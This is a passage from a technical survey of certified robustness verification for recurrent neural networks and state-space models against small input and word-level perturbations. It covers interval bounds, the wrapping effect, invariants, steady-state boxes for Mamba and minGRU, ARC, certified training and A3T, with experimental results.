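| Largest change | 2 triangles | 4 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97% (7.8) | 97% (18.7) | 97% (38.0) |
| 0.014 | 68% (12.1) | 93% (19.7) | 96% (38.7) |
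| 0.020 | 18% (14.5) | 54% (21.7) | 64% (38.4) |

For small changes, the finest division takes almost five times as long and certifies no more inputs. For larger changes, it more than triples the number of certificates, but most of that gain comes from going to four rectangles. A verifier could save time by starting with a coarse division and using a finer one only for the inputs that fail. With several planes, the choice between Prover's objective and DeepPrism's matters less, because gradient descent removes much of the difference.

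### Splitting selected neurons

The verifier of Lin and Hong, published in June 2026, splits the problem into cases instead of averaging several planes. It cuts a neuron's range at zero, but only if the range includes both negative and positive values, and uses POPQORN's bounds for each case. A ReLU unit is linear on either side of zero, so the cut eliminates that neuron's relaxation error. Zero isn't always the best place to cut for tanh and sigmoid, so in the LSTM tests the verifier searches for the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower lines.

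The choice of which neurons to split is critical, because a network with 100 hidden neurons and 20 steps has 2,000 candidates, and splitting all of them would give 2^2000 cases. Lin and Hong rank the candidates with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each one contributes to the model's output, and keep only the top five. They split these in the order the network computes them, because a tighter range at an early step also tightens the ranges computed after it. After a split at step t, the verifier recomputes the forward bounds only for later steps, but it must recompute the output bounds for each case. There are at most 31 splits, the number in a complete binary tree of depth five.

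To measure the gain, the researchers took 50 inputs per model and increased the permitted distance in steps of 0.001 until the version without splitting failed. They then tried refinement at that distance. On CIFAR-10 images read as sequences, with 16 hidden numbers, the results were:

| Steps | Activation | Inputs that needed refinement | Proved by refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | ReLU | 43 | 24 |
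| 8 | tanh | 50 | 35 |
| 32 | ReLU | 50 | 18 |
| 32 | tanh | 50 | 16 |

A success means that refinement proved robustness at the first distance where the basic method could not. This distance may be only 0.001 further, so 35 successes out of 50 do not imply a large increase in the certified distance. Refinement also helps less in wider networks, where five neurons are a smaller part of the total. With 64 hidden numbers and 32 steps, it succeeded for 12 of 50 inputs with ReLU and 4 of 50 with tanh.

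Refinement took longer than the basic method in every configuration. The ranking requires one calculation per input and takes longer for longer sequences, but the verifier spends most of the additional time on the cases themselves. Networks with tanh take longer than those with ReLU because the verifier must fit new lines around the tanh curve in every case, while a ReLU unit needs no such lines once it is split.

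For LSTMs with 8 hidden numbers, refinement proved robustness for 38 of the 49 inputs that needed refinement when the sequence had two steps, and for 15 of 50 when it had seven. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to the gates, because each additional step adds four gate relaxations and a split removes only one source of error. The longest LSTM sequence they tested had seven steps, about a third the length of a 20-word sentence.

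## How the cost grows with sequence length

Sentences of 20 words are short for current models, which often read thousands of words at a time. As the text gets longer, most verifiers need more computation and their bounds tend to widen. But for some recurrent models, a fixed amount of computation is enough to bound the state after a text of any length.

### Unrolling

To unroll a recurrent network, a verifier makes one copy of the cell for each input symbol and feeds the state from each copy into the next. The result is an ordinary feedforward network, which existing verifiers can process. Unrolling a network with n state numbers over t steps adds (t − 1) × n nodes. With 200 state numbers and one step per word, that is 3,800 added nodes for 20 words and 399,800 for 2,000 words.

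Interval methods evaluate each copy of the network a fixed number of times, so their work grows in proportion to the sequence length, as in ARC. Full backsubstitution takes work that grows with the square of the length. Complete verifiers can take time exponential in the number of nodes.

Uncertainty can also build up along the chain. Suppose the state is a single number with h_t = a h_{t−1} + u_t, where a is fixed and each u_t may vary by up to δ in either direction. The radius of the interval for h_t, which is half its width, then follows

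r_t = |a| r_{t−1} + δ.

For a = 0.5 the radius never exceeds 2δ. After 100 steps it reaches 100δ for a = 1 and about 138,000δ for a = 1.1. These intervals are exact, because the true state can vary that much. When the state contains several numbers, the bounds can grow even if the true range doesn't.

Errors in linear bounds are harder to remove for longer sequences. Lin and Hong refined the bounds by splitting neurons in networks with 16 ReLU neurons, using pen-stroke data. This let them complete 20 of 50 failed proofs at 30 steps, but only 5 of 50 at 45 steps.

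### The wrapping effect

A box has sides parallel to the axes. If a step rotates the set of states, the verifier has to put a new, larger box around the rotated one, and it repeats this at every step. This enlargement is the wrapping effect, which Moore described in 1966. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state numbers, p and q:

p_t = 0.6 p_{t−1} + 0.6 q_{t−1} + 0.5 x_t

q_t = −0.6 p_{t−1} + 0.6 q_{t−1} + 0.5 x_t,

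where both start at 0 and each input x_t lies between −ε and ε. Without the input, a step rotates the point (p, q) by 45 degrees and multiplies its distance from the origin by 0.6√2, or about 0.85. The effect of old inputs therefore dies out, and the distance never exceeds about 4.67ε.

Now suppose a verifier knows only that p and q both lie between −r and r. The largest possible value of the next p is 0.6r + 0.6r + 0.5ε, and the same bound holds for q. The radius of the box therefore follows

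r_t = 1.2 r_{t−1} + 0.5ε, which gives r_t = 2.5ε (1.2^t − 1).

The factor 1.2 has a geometric explanation. A square rotated by 45 degrees only fits into an upright square with sides √2 times as long. The step shrinks the square by a factor of 0.85 and wrapping enlarges it by 1.41, so it grows by 20% each time. The largest values of p, as multiples of ε, are:

| Step | True maximum | Upper bound from the box |
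|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 93.3 |
| 50 | 3.0 | about 22,700 |

Disks avoid this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. If a verifier treats (p, q) as one complex number and encloses it in a disk, the disk's radius stays below 4.67ε. For fixed rotations of this kind, Xie and Alanwar prove that the disk's radius is at most π/2 times the distance from its centre to the farthest reachable state, however long the input is.

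Another way to keep boxes bounded is to restrict the weights. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies linear updates h_t = A h_{t−1} + B u_t in which every coordinate of every input vector may move by δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the box radius never exceeds

δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖).

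The matrix in the example above has ‖A‖ = 1.2. Penalizing values of ‖A‖ above 1 during training raised the certified share of a toxic-comment dataset from 41% to 59%.

The intervals are not exact for all linear updates in general, and the condition is not the exact threshold for bounded boxes, although Thapliyal describes them that way. Replacing 0.6 by 0.4 in the rotation example gives ‖A‖ = 0.8, and the boxes stay bounded but are still wider than the true range. A matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has ‖A‖ = 10.5, yet its boxes settle at a finite size. The second number's range settles by itself, and after that it adds only a fixed amount at each step to the first number's range, which is also halved at each step.

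### Invariants in place of copies

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, used invariants to avoid unrolling. Their toy network has one memory unit, a number m that passes from step to step, and computes

v_t = ReLU(m_t + x_t), with m_1 = 0 and m_{t+1} = v_t.

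Each input lies between −3 and 3, and the task is to prove that the output v_t stays below 16 for five steps. The proposed invariant is m_t ≤ 3(t − 1). It holds at t = 1 because m_1 = 0. If it holds at step t, then v_t is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the invariant also holds at step t + 1.

The verifier then builds a "snapshot network", a single copy of the cell with m and t as extra inputs. An ordinary feedforward verifier checks whether the output can reach 16 when t is between 1 and 5 and m satisfies the invariant. The output is at most 12 + 3 = 15, so the property holds. The snapshot network would be the same size for 500 steps.

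To find an invariant automatically, Jacoby and colleagues look for slopes α_low and α_high such that

α_low (t − 1) ≤ m_t ≤ α_high (t − 1).

With one memory unit, a binary search finds the upper slope. The search raises the slope if the verifier can't prove the invariant, and lowers it if the verifier proves the invariant but not the desired property. When a layer has several memory units, each unit's bound depends on the others, so an optimisation program chooses all the slopes together. This program includes every time step, but only for one layer at a time, and it was never the slowest part in the experiments.

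The benchmark used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons each, with two to eight memory units per recurrent layer. Each network was tested on 25 random inputs, repeated for every length from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 6 × 25 × 19 = 2,850 queries. Every input value could move by up to 0.01 at each step. Each query tested only whether the second-ranked speaker could overtake the first, so a proof did not rule out that one of the other 18 speakers could.

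The verifier proved 1,919 queries (67%) and left 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds, the average 48.67 seconds and the maximum 95 minutes. On a smaller network with 180 steps, the verifier took 2.5 seconds, while an earlier verifier based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

Longer sequences still led to fewer proofs, because a linear bound keeps growing even when the state doesn't. Suppose the toy network halved its memory at each step, so that v_t = ReLU(0.5 m_t + x_t). The true state would always stay below 6. But m_2 can be 3, so the bound's slope must be at least 3, and the invariant would allow values up to 57 at step 20. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how later work used star sets to address the limits of unrolling and invariants. A star set represents a set of states by linear constraints on a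 few variables.

### State-space models

A state-space model updates its state by

h_t = T_t h_{t−1} + u_t,

where the matrix T_t and the vector u_t do not depend on the state. In many of these models T_t is diagonal, so each number in the state, called a channel, never mixes with the others inside the recurrence. This gives the update h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + u_t of Mamba and minGRU, where a_t always lies between 0 and 1.

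Xie and Alanwar's paper of November 2026 asks when interval bounds remain useful however long the input is. Their answer depends on the update:

| Models | Update | Boxes over a long input |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, minGRU, S4D with real factors | scales each channel by a nonnegative factor | the recurrence loses no precision |
| S4D with complex factors | rotates and scales each channel | can grow without limit |
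| LSTM, GRU | uses gates that depend on the state | can fill much of the possible range |

In the first row, the update cannot rotate a box, so there is no wrapping. Given the intervals for a_t and u_t, the range of each channel is exact at every step, as it was for the adding network.

The verifier can still lose precision when it computes the intervals for a_t and u_t. In minGRU, a = 1 − z and u = z × g, so both depend on the same gate value z. Suppose g is always 1 and z lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A state of 1 then stays at exactly 1, because (1 − z) + z = 1. Interval arithmetic treats a and u as independent numbers between 0.4 and 0.6, so after one step it gives [0.8, 1.2]. Over many steps the interval widens toward a limit of about [0.67, 1.5].

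The second row is the rotation example in another form, since multiplication by a complex number rotates a point in the plane. A factor with absolute value |λ| and angle θ makes the box grow or shrink by

|λ| (|cos θ| + |sin θ|)

per step. This can exceed 1 even though |λ| is below 1.

In an LSTM, the functions that keep the state bounded also limit the growth of the boxes. Xie and Alanwar used the matrix in the rotation example to build an LSTM with two hidden numbers. For every ε above 0, the box for each hidden number eventually becomes at least 0.943 wide, out of a possible 2. With ε = 10^−8, the box reaches half this width after 90 steps, but the states from 2,000 random input sequences were less than 4 × 10^−8 apart.

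### The steady-state box of one channel

For a channel with nonnegative factors below 1, a verifier can compute the final box directly. Let the state lie within r of a centre c. Write a_c and a_r for the centre and radius of the factor's interval, u_c and u_r for those of the input term, and a_max = a_c + a_r for the largest factor. For any a, h and u in their intervals,

ah + u − (a_c c + u_c) = (a − a_c)c + a(h − c) + (u − u_c).

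The three terms on the right are at most a_r|c|, a_max r and u_r in size. The next box therefore has

c′ = a_c c + u_c

r′ = a_max r + a_r|c| + u_r.

Since a_max is below 1, repeated steps bring both values towards a limit. Setting c′ = c and r′ = r gives

c* = u_c / (1 − a_c)

r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r) / (1 − a_max).

Once the state is inside this box, no permitted input can take it out. In the minGRU example, where both a and u lie in [0.4, 0.6], the formula gives c* = 1 and r* = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the box is [0.5, 1.5]. This is slightly wider than the interval [0.67, 1.5] above because the formula bounds the three terms separately.

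### Certificates for contexts of any length

Suppose a model reads a long context before the document it has to classify. If the context consists of copies of one passage, the verifier can treat each copy as one large step. This step has the same form as a single update, so it also has a steady-state box. In a model with several layers, the boxes from one layer are the inputs to the next. The verifier then processes the document, starting from the steady-state boxes. It makes a fixed number of passes over one copy of the passage and one pass over the document, so the work does not grow with the number of copies.

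The resulting certificate applies only to the limit of infinitely many copies. Xie and Alanwar show this with a single channel where a = 0.5, u lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the model is correct if the final state is above 1.45. The steady-state box is [1.8, 2.2], so the verifier certifies the infinite context. But with one context word and one document word, the state can be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.35, and the model fails.

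A second certificate covers any number of copies, including zero. The channel starts at 0, so after k copies the centre of its box is (1 − π^k)c*, where π is the product of the a_c values over one passage. All these centres lie between 0 and c*, and a single radius is large enough for all the boxes. In the example, the combined box after the document is [0.9, 2.2], so the verifier correctly abstains for the threshold of 1.45 but would certify a threshold of 0.875.

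Both certificates require the original passage to repeat, though each copy may change differently. Xie and Alanwar extend the second certificate to arbitrary contexts made from a fixed set of words by using one box that contains all the words' vectors. In their tests, this worked mainly for sets of one word. For models trained with the second certificate, it covered 85.5% of documents with Mamba and 75.7% with minGRU when the set had one word, and none when it had 8 or 64.

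### Tests on trained models

The experiments used film reviews of up to 512 words and small models with two layers of width 64. The first test moved every coordinate of every word vector by a tiny amount ε and measured looseness, which is the loss of margin in the interval bounds divided by the loss of margin predicted from the model's gradients. For Mamba, minGRU and real S4D, looseness ranged from about 500 to 178,000. The bounds were already loose at 256 words, and lengthening the context to 4,096 words multiplied each model's median looseness by only 0.69 to 1.06.

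For ε = 10^−8, the infinite-context certificate covered 84% to 93.5% of documents, while the certificate for every number of copies covered at most 0.5%. A synonym substitution changes the input far more than this ε allows, and the normally trained models had no certified documents under it.

The complex S4D models behaved as the theory predicts. With boxes, looseness was about 10^65 without any context, and with 1,024 words of context the bounds exceeded the range of 64-bit numbers on almost every document. With disks and the same weights, looseness stayed near 6,000 at every length, and the infinite-context certificate covered 89% of documents for one model tested and 93.5% for the other.

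Tests on LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of LSTMs) changed a single word and measured the certified radius, which is the largest change the verifier could certify. When the changed word was 16 steps before the end, the radius was at most 0.012% of its value for the last word. When the word was 128 or more steps before the end, boxes could not certify any change. On Mamba, the certified radius instead grew with distance, by a factor of 9.7 to 18 over 1,024 steps, because distant words affect the output less.

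Linear bounds worked over more steps on the gated models, but each bound took 160 to 181 seconds to compute at 64 steps. Zonotopes, shapes that record some of the links between numbers, also worked over more steps. The researchers had predicted that zonotopes would retain a tenth of their initial radius over 1,024 steps on 80% of LSTM documents, but they did so on 14% to 58.5%, depending on the model.

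### Training for long contexts

Training a model to have narrow intervals on short documents does not ensure narrow intervals after long contexts. In a minGRU channel with a fixed factor a and u = (1 − a)g, where g lies between −1 and 1, the interval's radius after n words is 1 − a^n. With a = 0.99999, the radius is only 0.005 after 512 words, but it approaches 1 as n grows. Training can therefore reduce the measured uncertainty by making the channel change more slowly, without making g any less uncertain.

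The first training study found this problem in Mamba and minGRU. With synonym substitutions allowed at every position, the average shares of certified documents over three training runs were:

| Model | Document alone | Infinite context | Every number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 47.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| minGRU | 52.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| S4D, real factors | 42.5% | 39.8% | 33.2% |

S4D avoids the problem because its input term does not shrink when the factor a approaches 1. All these models had low ordinary accuracy, between 62% and 68%.

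A second study added the certificate for every number of copies to the training loss and capped each channel's time constant at 512 words. The minGRU models reached 83.7% ordinary accuracy, and the certificate for every number of copies covered 72.2% of documents. Mamba kept 99% of the certificates it had for the document alone, but its ordinary accuracy averaged 9.9 points lower than with a gentler training schedule, and two of the three runs ended below 78%. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 28.6 points to a gain of 8.8.

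Training Mamba on the infinite-context certificate instead reduced accuracy by only 2.2 points and preserved at least 80% of the certificates at infinite context. Using the gentler schedule alone preserved 78.5%, so part of the collapse in the first study came from its training schedule.

The certificates cover text before the document. Xie and Alanwar prove that one box per document cannot certify documents with different labels for every length of text that follows them. Every factor is below 1, so two documents followed by the same long text eventually produce almost the same output, and the model can't label both correctly. In the models with the 512-word limit, no trace of the document was detectable after 4,096 further words.

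### Independent changes and budgets

All these certificates assume that each position has its own box and that an adversary may choose any point in every box. For synonyms, these are the boxes of Jia and colleagues, which ignore any budget on the number of replacements. Ignoring the budget makes steady-state boxes possible without counting changes, but it can make them much wider than a specification with a budget requires. If a channel has a = 0.99 and each replacement changes u by at most d, unlimited replacements can move the state by up to d/(1 − 0.99) = 100d, but two replacements can move it by at most d + 0.99d = 1.99d, however long the text is.

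This model doesn't cover insertions or deletions. Deleting one word moves every later word to a new position, where the box generally doesn't include it. The certificate for repeated passages allows the length to vary, but only by whole copies of the passage placed before the document. ARC's boxes can handle such edits and budgets, but only for one input of known length.

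## Measured cost, lost precision and ways to limit both

The number of cell evaluations measures how much computation a verifier does, but not how many robust inputs it fails to certify. Experiments with ARC suggest that ARC's loss of precision becomes a problem well before its running time does.

### ARC with growing budgets

Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM on SST2 film reviews to withstand up to two duplicated words and two synonym substitutions. They then raised both limits together from 1 to 5 without retraining the model. The last column of the table gives the corrected bound on ARC's steps per word, (n + 1) × ∏(δ_k + 1), which equals 3(δ + 1)² for two rules with the same limit δ. The other figures are percentages of the test set.

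| Each budget | Certified | Exhaustive | HotFlip attack | Steps per word, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 71.2 | 12 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 27 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 61.9 | 68.9 | 48 |
| 4 | 45.0 | – | 67.9 | 75 |
| 5 | 41.7 | – | 67.6 | 108 |

The bound on the work grows ninefold from the first row to the last, where the largest perturbation space for a single sentence has about 10^10 variants. Enumerating that space at a million variants per second would take nearly three hours. Certifying the whole test set of 1,821 sentences took 3.6 minutes on average on a single V100 graphics processor, or about 0.12 seconds per sentence. The paper reports only the average time, so it doesn't show whether the running time grew with the budgets as the bound does.

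The gap between exhaustive and certified accuracy widens from 3.6 points to 8.6 and then 12.4. ARC certifies 95% of the robust sentences when both budgets are 1, but only 80% when both are 3. Over the same range, exhaustive accuracy falls by 5.4 points and certified accuracy by 14.2, so most of the decline in certified accuracy comes from looser bounds rather than a less robust model.

Exhaustive accuracy can't exceed 61.9% for budgets of 4 and 5, because they permit every variant that a budget of 3 permits. The gap is therefore at most 16.9 points for a budget of 4 and 20.2 for a budget of 5. These limits are tighter than the ones from HotFlip.

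The certified figures are probably all a little too low, because they predate Zhang's correction to the code for duplications. For budgets of 2, the corrected figure is 58.7%, which narrows the gap from 8.6 points to 5.3. The 2024 thesis gives no corrected figures for the other rows.

Precision also depends on the kind of change. Zhang and colleagues trained another LSTM for stop-word deletions and synonyms and tested it with budgets of 1, 2 and 3. Certified accuracy was 75.2%, 72.5% and 72.2%, and exhaustive accuracy was 77.6%, 77.0% and 76.0%. The gap between them never exceeded 4.5 points, although these rules have as many sub-budgets as duplications and synonyms. This is probably because each box has to cover fewer states, since a sentence has only a few stop words to delete, while any of its words may be duplicated.

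### Smaller budgets and narrower rules

Lowering the budgets reduces the number of boxes and the number of states each box must cover, but the certificate then covers fewer edits. On the longer IMDB reviews, Zhang and colleagues trained one bidirectional LSTM for a single synonym substitution and another for two. ARC certified 77.8% of the reviews for one substitution and 71.0% for two. Exhaustive accuracy was 82.6% and 78.2%, respectively.

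Using fewer rules also reduces the number of evaluations, but it doesn't always improve precision. The film-review specification with five rules has a bound of 288 steps per word, compared with 27 for two duplications and two synonyms. ARC still certified 74.2% of the sentences under the five rules, only 2.9 points below exhaustive accuracy. Even for a normally trained LSTM, it certified 21.0% under the five rules, compared with at most 4.6% under the broader pairs of rules. Four of the five rules rarely apply because they match only certain phrases or punctuation marks. Narrowing the match conditions can therefore improve precision more than removing rules.

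Another option is to limit where changes may occur. In their 2020 experiments on a classifier that reads news articles character by character, Zhang and colleagues allowed typing errors only in the first 30 or 35 characters. This kept the perturbation spaces small enough to enumerate, but the results do not cover errors later in the text.

### Less work for the same bounds

Skipping ARC's empty sets of states saves storage and bookkeeping without affecting the guarantee. Most of the sets are empty because the position in the original sentence and the sub-budget determine the output length. For 20 words with up to two duplications and two synonyms, 21 positions, 23 output lengths and 9 sub-budgets give 4,347 combinations, but at most 171 of the sets contain any state. For 2,000 words, there are about 36 million combinations and 18,000 non-empty sets. The storage and bookkeeping avoided would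 otherwise grow with the square of the sentence length.

Specialised code reduces running time without changing the number of evaluations. Zhang and colleagues wrote faster versions of ARC for stop-word deletions, duplications and synonym substitutions, and used them in every experiment except the one with the film-review rules.

The disadvantage is that each new rule needs new code, which can contain errors. The mistake in the code for duplications made the program cover too many variants, which lowered certified accuracy by only 3.3 points. If the program had covered too few, the certificates would have been invalid.

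### When to run an attack

If an attack finds a variant of an input that the model gets wrong, no proof of robustness exists for that input, so the verifier can skip it. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the remaining inputs still need a proof. Running the attack first saves time only if it is faster than the verifier.

An attack may take much longer than verification with interval bounds. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, using a convolutional network they had trained with interval bounds. A genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours. It kept 60 edited versions of each review and changed and recombined them over 40 rounds. When the verifier is this much faster, running it first and attacking only the inputs it fails to certify is better. Running the attack first makes more sense with a slow verifier such as POPQORN,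 which takes minutes per sentence.

The results for the LSTM with up to two duplications and two synonyms show what remains after both steps, using Zhang's corrected figure:

| Outcome | Share of test sentences |
|---|---|
| The model mislabels the original sentence | 19.8% |
| HotFlip finds a variant that the model mislabels | 10.2% |
| ARC certifies the sentence | 58.7% |
| Undecided | 11.3% |

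Only about one test sentence in nine needs exhaustive checking, which shows that some of these sentences (5.3% of the test set) are robust and the rest (6.0%) are not. With budgets of 5, the share left undecided before exhaustive checking rises to 25.9%, and many of those sentences have too many variants to enumerate.

### Training for narrow intervals

Certified training makes by far the largest difference to how much a verifier can prove. It adds the verifier's upper bound on the loss to the training objective, so the model learns to keep its intervals narrow and give correct answers.

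Ordinary training has no reason to do this. Suppose a model scores the correct label with

score = w·a − w·b + 0.2,

where a and b are two numbers in the state that always equal each other and lie between 0 and 1. The score is 0.2 for every input, whatever the positive weight w is, so the ordinary loss doesn't depend on w. Interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, which gives a lower bound of 0.2 − w. If the answer is correct when the score is positive, the proof fails for w = 1 and succeeds for w = 0.1. Training against the bound makes w smaller without changing any answer.

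Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum over the training examples:

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the worst loss),

where κ lies between 0 and 1. A larger κ generally yields a more robust model but lowers its ordinary accuracy.

The intervals of an untrained network are very wide, so training starts with small input boxes and gradually enlarges them, an approach called a curriculum. A factor ε shrinks each box towards the original word. If "movie" has the value 0.1 and its synonyms reach up to 0.4, the full interval is [0.1, 0.4], and ε = 0.5 reduces it to [0.1, 0.25]. Jia and colleagues raise ε from 0 to 1, and κ from 0 to its maximum, then train for some further epochs (passes through the training data) at the final values. Using the full boxes from the start reduced the certified accuracy of their convolutional network by 5 points, while keeping κ constant did no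 harm.

ARC's training uses the same method, with bounds that also cover deletions and duplications. For the LSTMs on SST2, Zhang and colleagues increased the loss weight and the box size over 16 epochs, then trained for another 8. In the 2021 paper, certified accuracy rose from 0.5–4.6% to 55.4–72.5%. The next table includes the 2024 corrections and gives certified accuracy first, then exhaustive accuracy. Each rule has a budget of 2.

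| Training | Deletions and synonyms | Duplications and synonyms | Deletions and duplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6 / 68.9 | 0.6 / 55.1 | 1.2 / 65.2 |
| With random variants | 5.5 / 74.4 | 0.4 / 61.5 | 0.4 / 68.3 |
| With HotFlip's variants | 4.3 / 74.6 | 0.0 / 62.0 | 0.0 / 68.7 |
| With ARC's loss bound | 72.5 / 77.0 | 58.7 / 64.0 | 69.4 / 74.6 |

Training on HotFlip's variants makes the model more robust but no easier to certify. ARC's training improves exhaustive accuracy by another 2.0 to 5.9 points and increases certified accuracy by more than 58 points in every column. Ordinary accuracy falls from 84.6% to 82.5%, 80.2% or 82.6%, depending on the column. Results were similar for bidirectional LSTMs, with certified accuracy between 59.8% and 70.9% after ARC's training and at most 8.2% after normal training. Tree-LSTMs also improved, but by less.

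A model that is easy to certify isn't always the most robust. On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with ASCC, a 2021 training method by Dong and colleagues that uses gradients to search for damaging points in a region around the synonyms. With up to two substitutions, 80.8% of the reviews were robust for the ASCC model and 78.2% for the ARC model. ARC certified 71.0% of the reviews for the ARC model and none for the ASCC model. Someone who needs only a robust model might prefer ASCC here, but would have no proof for any individual review.

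The gains were just as large when Jia and colleagues allowed any number of words to change. Certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 0.0% to 63.0% for an LSTM and from 0.1% to 74.2% for a convolutional network. Under the genetic attack, the models still classified 64.7% and 75.0% of the reviews correctly, so for each model less than 2% of the reviews were classified correctly under attack but not certified.

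These results depended on the layer that transforms the word vectors before the verifier forms its boxes. Without that layer, or with it applied after the boxes were formed, the convolutional network's certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2% on the development set (the reviews set aside for tuning).

Certified training took two to four times as long per epoch as ordinary training. It also lowered the convolutional network's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81%. The robust network reached only 86% accuracy on the reviews it had trained on, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

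In more recent tests by Xie and Alanwar, the looseness of the interval bounds was at least 500 for normally trained models but between 1.65 and 2.01 after certified training.

Once the intervals are this tight, bounds that take more computation may bring no benefit. Xie and Alanwar also tried CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner neurons and linear bounds for the output. On models trained with intervals, it certified 9% to 48% of the documents, compared with 38.5% to 59% for intervals alone. The software they used for CROWN-IBP computed looser intervals for the inner neurons, so this comparison does not show that linear bounds are worse in general.

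### Searching one part and abstracting the rest

Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training), which divides the transformation rules into two groups. A search finds up to k damaging variants of an input using the rules in one group. For each variant, interval bounds cover every change that the other group can make. Training minimises the largest of the resulting losses.

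The researchers divided the rules by hand, using intervals for substitutions and search for swaps, deletions, insertions and duplications. Intervals suit substitutions because a substitution leaves every other word in its place.

The loss computed by A3T isn't a certificate, because it can be above or below the true maximum. The intervals may overestimate the damage, and the search may miss the worst variant. Certification requires an interval bound for every variant that the first group can produce.

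Such a complete search would be sound because changes may not overlap, so the words that the second group may change are still in the text after the first group's changes. The bound may also cover a few extra sentences, such as one in which a synonym replaces one copy of a duplicated word.

For a 20-word sentence with up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions, the choice of group matters a great deal:

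| Searched completely | Covered by intervals | Sentences searched | Interval evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ARC) | Duplications and synonyms | 1 | 495 |
| Duplications | Synonyms | 211 | 22,256 |
| Synonyms, 8 per word | Duplications | 12,321 | about 1.7 million |

Searching the duplications takes 45 times as many evaluations as ARC, but the bounds are usually tighter because no box has to combine sentences in which different words are duplicated. A verifier could use this method for sentences that ARC leaves undecided. Searching the synonyms would take far more evaluations, because each word has several synonyms but can be duplicated in only one way.

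Training with A3T worked well for convolutional networks. On SST2, with up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions, exhaustive accuracy was 47.9% after normal training, 56.0% after training on HotFlip's variants and 62.7% after A3T with a full search of the duplications. Ordinary accuracy fell from 82.4% to 79.0%.

The evidence that splitting beats intervals alone is less clear. Only one combination in the 2020 paper, swapping and substituting characters, could be trained both ways. On AG News, exhaustive accuracy was almost the same, at 86.9% with intervals alone and 86.8% with A3T. On SST2, intervals alone gave 47.0%, which the paper describes as much lower than A3T's results. But its table gives 35.2% for A3T with HotFlip and 48.7% for A3T with full search, and the gain printed next to the 48.7% would fit 38.7% instead. Intervals alone had a clearer disadvantage in ordinary accuracy,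 which was 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T with full search.

A3T's abstraction works only if the model's first layer computes weighted sums of the input, so it does not apply to recurrent networks. ARC-A3T, from the 2021 paper, uses ARC's bounds instead. During training it enumerates the changes in one group and abstracts those in the other. ARC then tries to certify the finished model for all the changes together. The results for LSTMs on SST2, with a budget of 2 for each rule and the 2024 corrections, were:

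| Rules | Abstracted in training | Ordinary | Exhaustive | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | Deletions only | 83.2 | 68.6 | 15.1 |
| Deletions and synonyms | Synonyms only | 81.4 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Deletions and synonyms | Both | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplications and synonyms | Duplications only | 82.6 | 66.7 | 16.8 |
| Duplications and synonyms | Synonyms only | 83.0 | 65.4 | 54.2 |
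| Duplications and synonyms | Both | 80.2 | 64.0 | 58.7 |

For deletions and synonyms, abstracting both during training gave the most robust model and the most certificates. For duplications and synonyms, the split versions were more accurate and slightly more robust, but ARC certified fewer sentences. Certified accuracy stayed below 17% when training did not abstract the synonyms, probably because a set of synonyms makes the cell's input uncertain, while a deletion or duplication only changes which known words the cell reads. If training can abstract only one group, these results suggest choosing the synonyms.

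### Other architectures and newer tests

These experiments used small LSTMs that classify film reviews, mostly single sentences. Current language models have billions of parameters and many layers.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* extended ARC to causal transformers, also starting with a small model. Zhang tested a transformer with one layer and two attention heads and left out layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the numbers in each layer. On SST2, with up to two duplications and two synonym substitutions, training with ARC raised certified accuracy from 9.06% to 64.80% and exhaustive accuracy from 63.32% to 72.71%. Accuracy on unchanged sentences fell by only 0.7 points, to 79.19%. This was lower than the LSTM's accuracy, but the transformer was more robust, and ARC certified 6 points more of the test set for it than for the LSTM.

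Verifying recurrent layers can also be slow in models that process images. *STR-Cert* (2024) certifies models that read text in photographs against small changes to the pixels. Certification took an average of 49 seconds per image for a model with one LSTM layer, 92 seconds for one with two, and 14 seconds for a vision transformer with none. For both LSTM models, the share of images certified dropped sharply when the predicted text was longer than nine characters. The paper attributes the loss of precision to the products in the LSTM's gates.

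No one appears to have repeated ARC's scaling experiment on a larger model. The closest recent test is the November 2026 study by Xie and Alanwar. Its models are also small and were not pretrained on other text. The study excludes deletions and duplications, and it allows synonyms at every position without a budget, so it doesn't show how precision changes as budgets grow.

For the normally trained models in that study, interval bounds certified no documents as robust to synonym substitution, while attacks failed on about half of the documents. The true share of robust documents could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 50%.

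## Certificates from sampling and from sensitivity bounds

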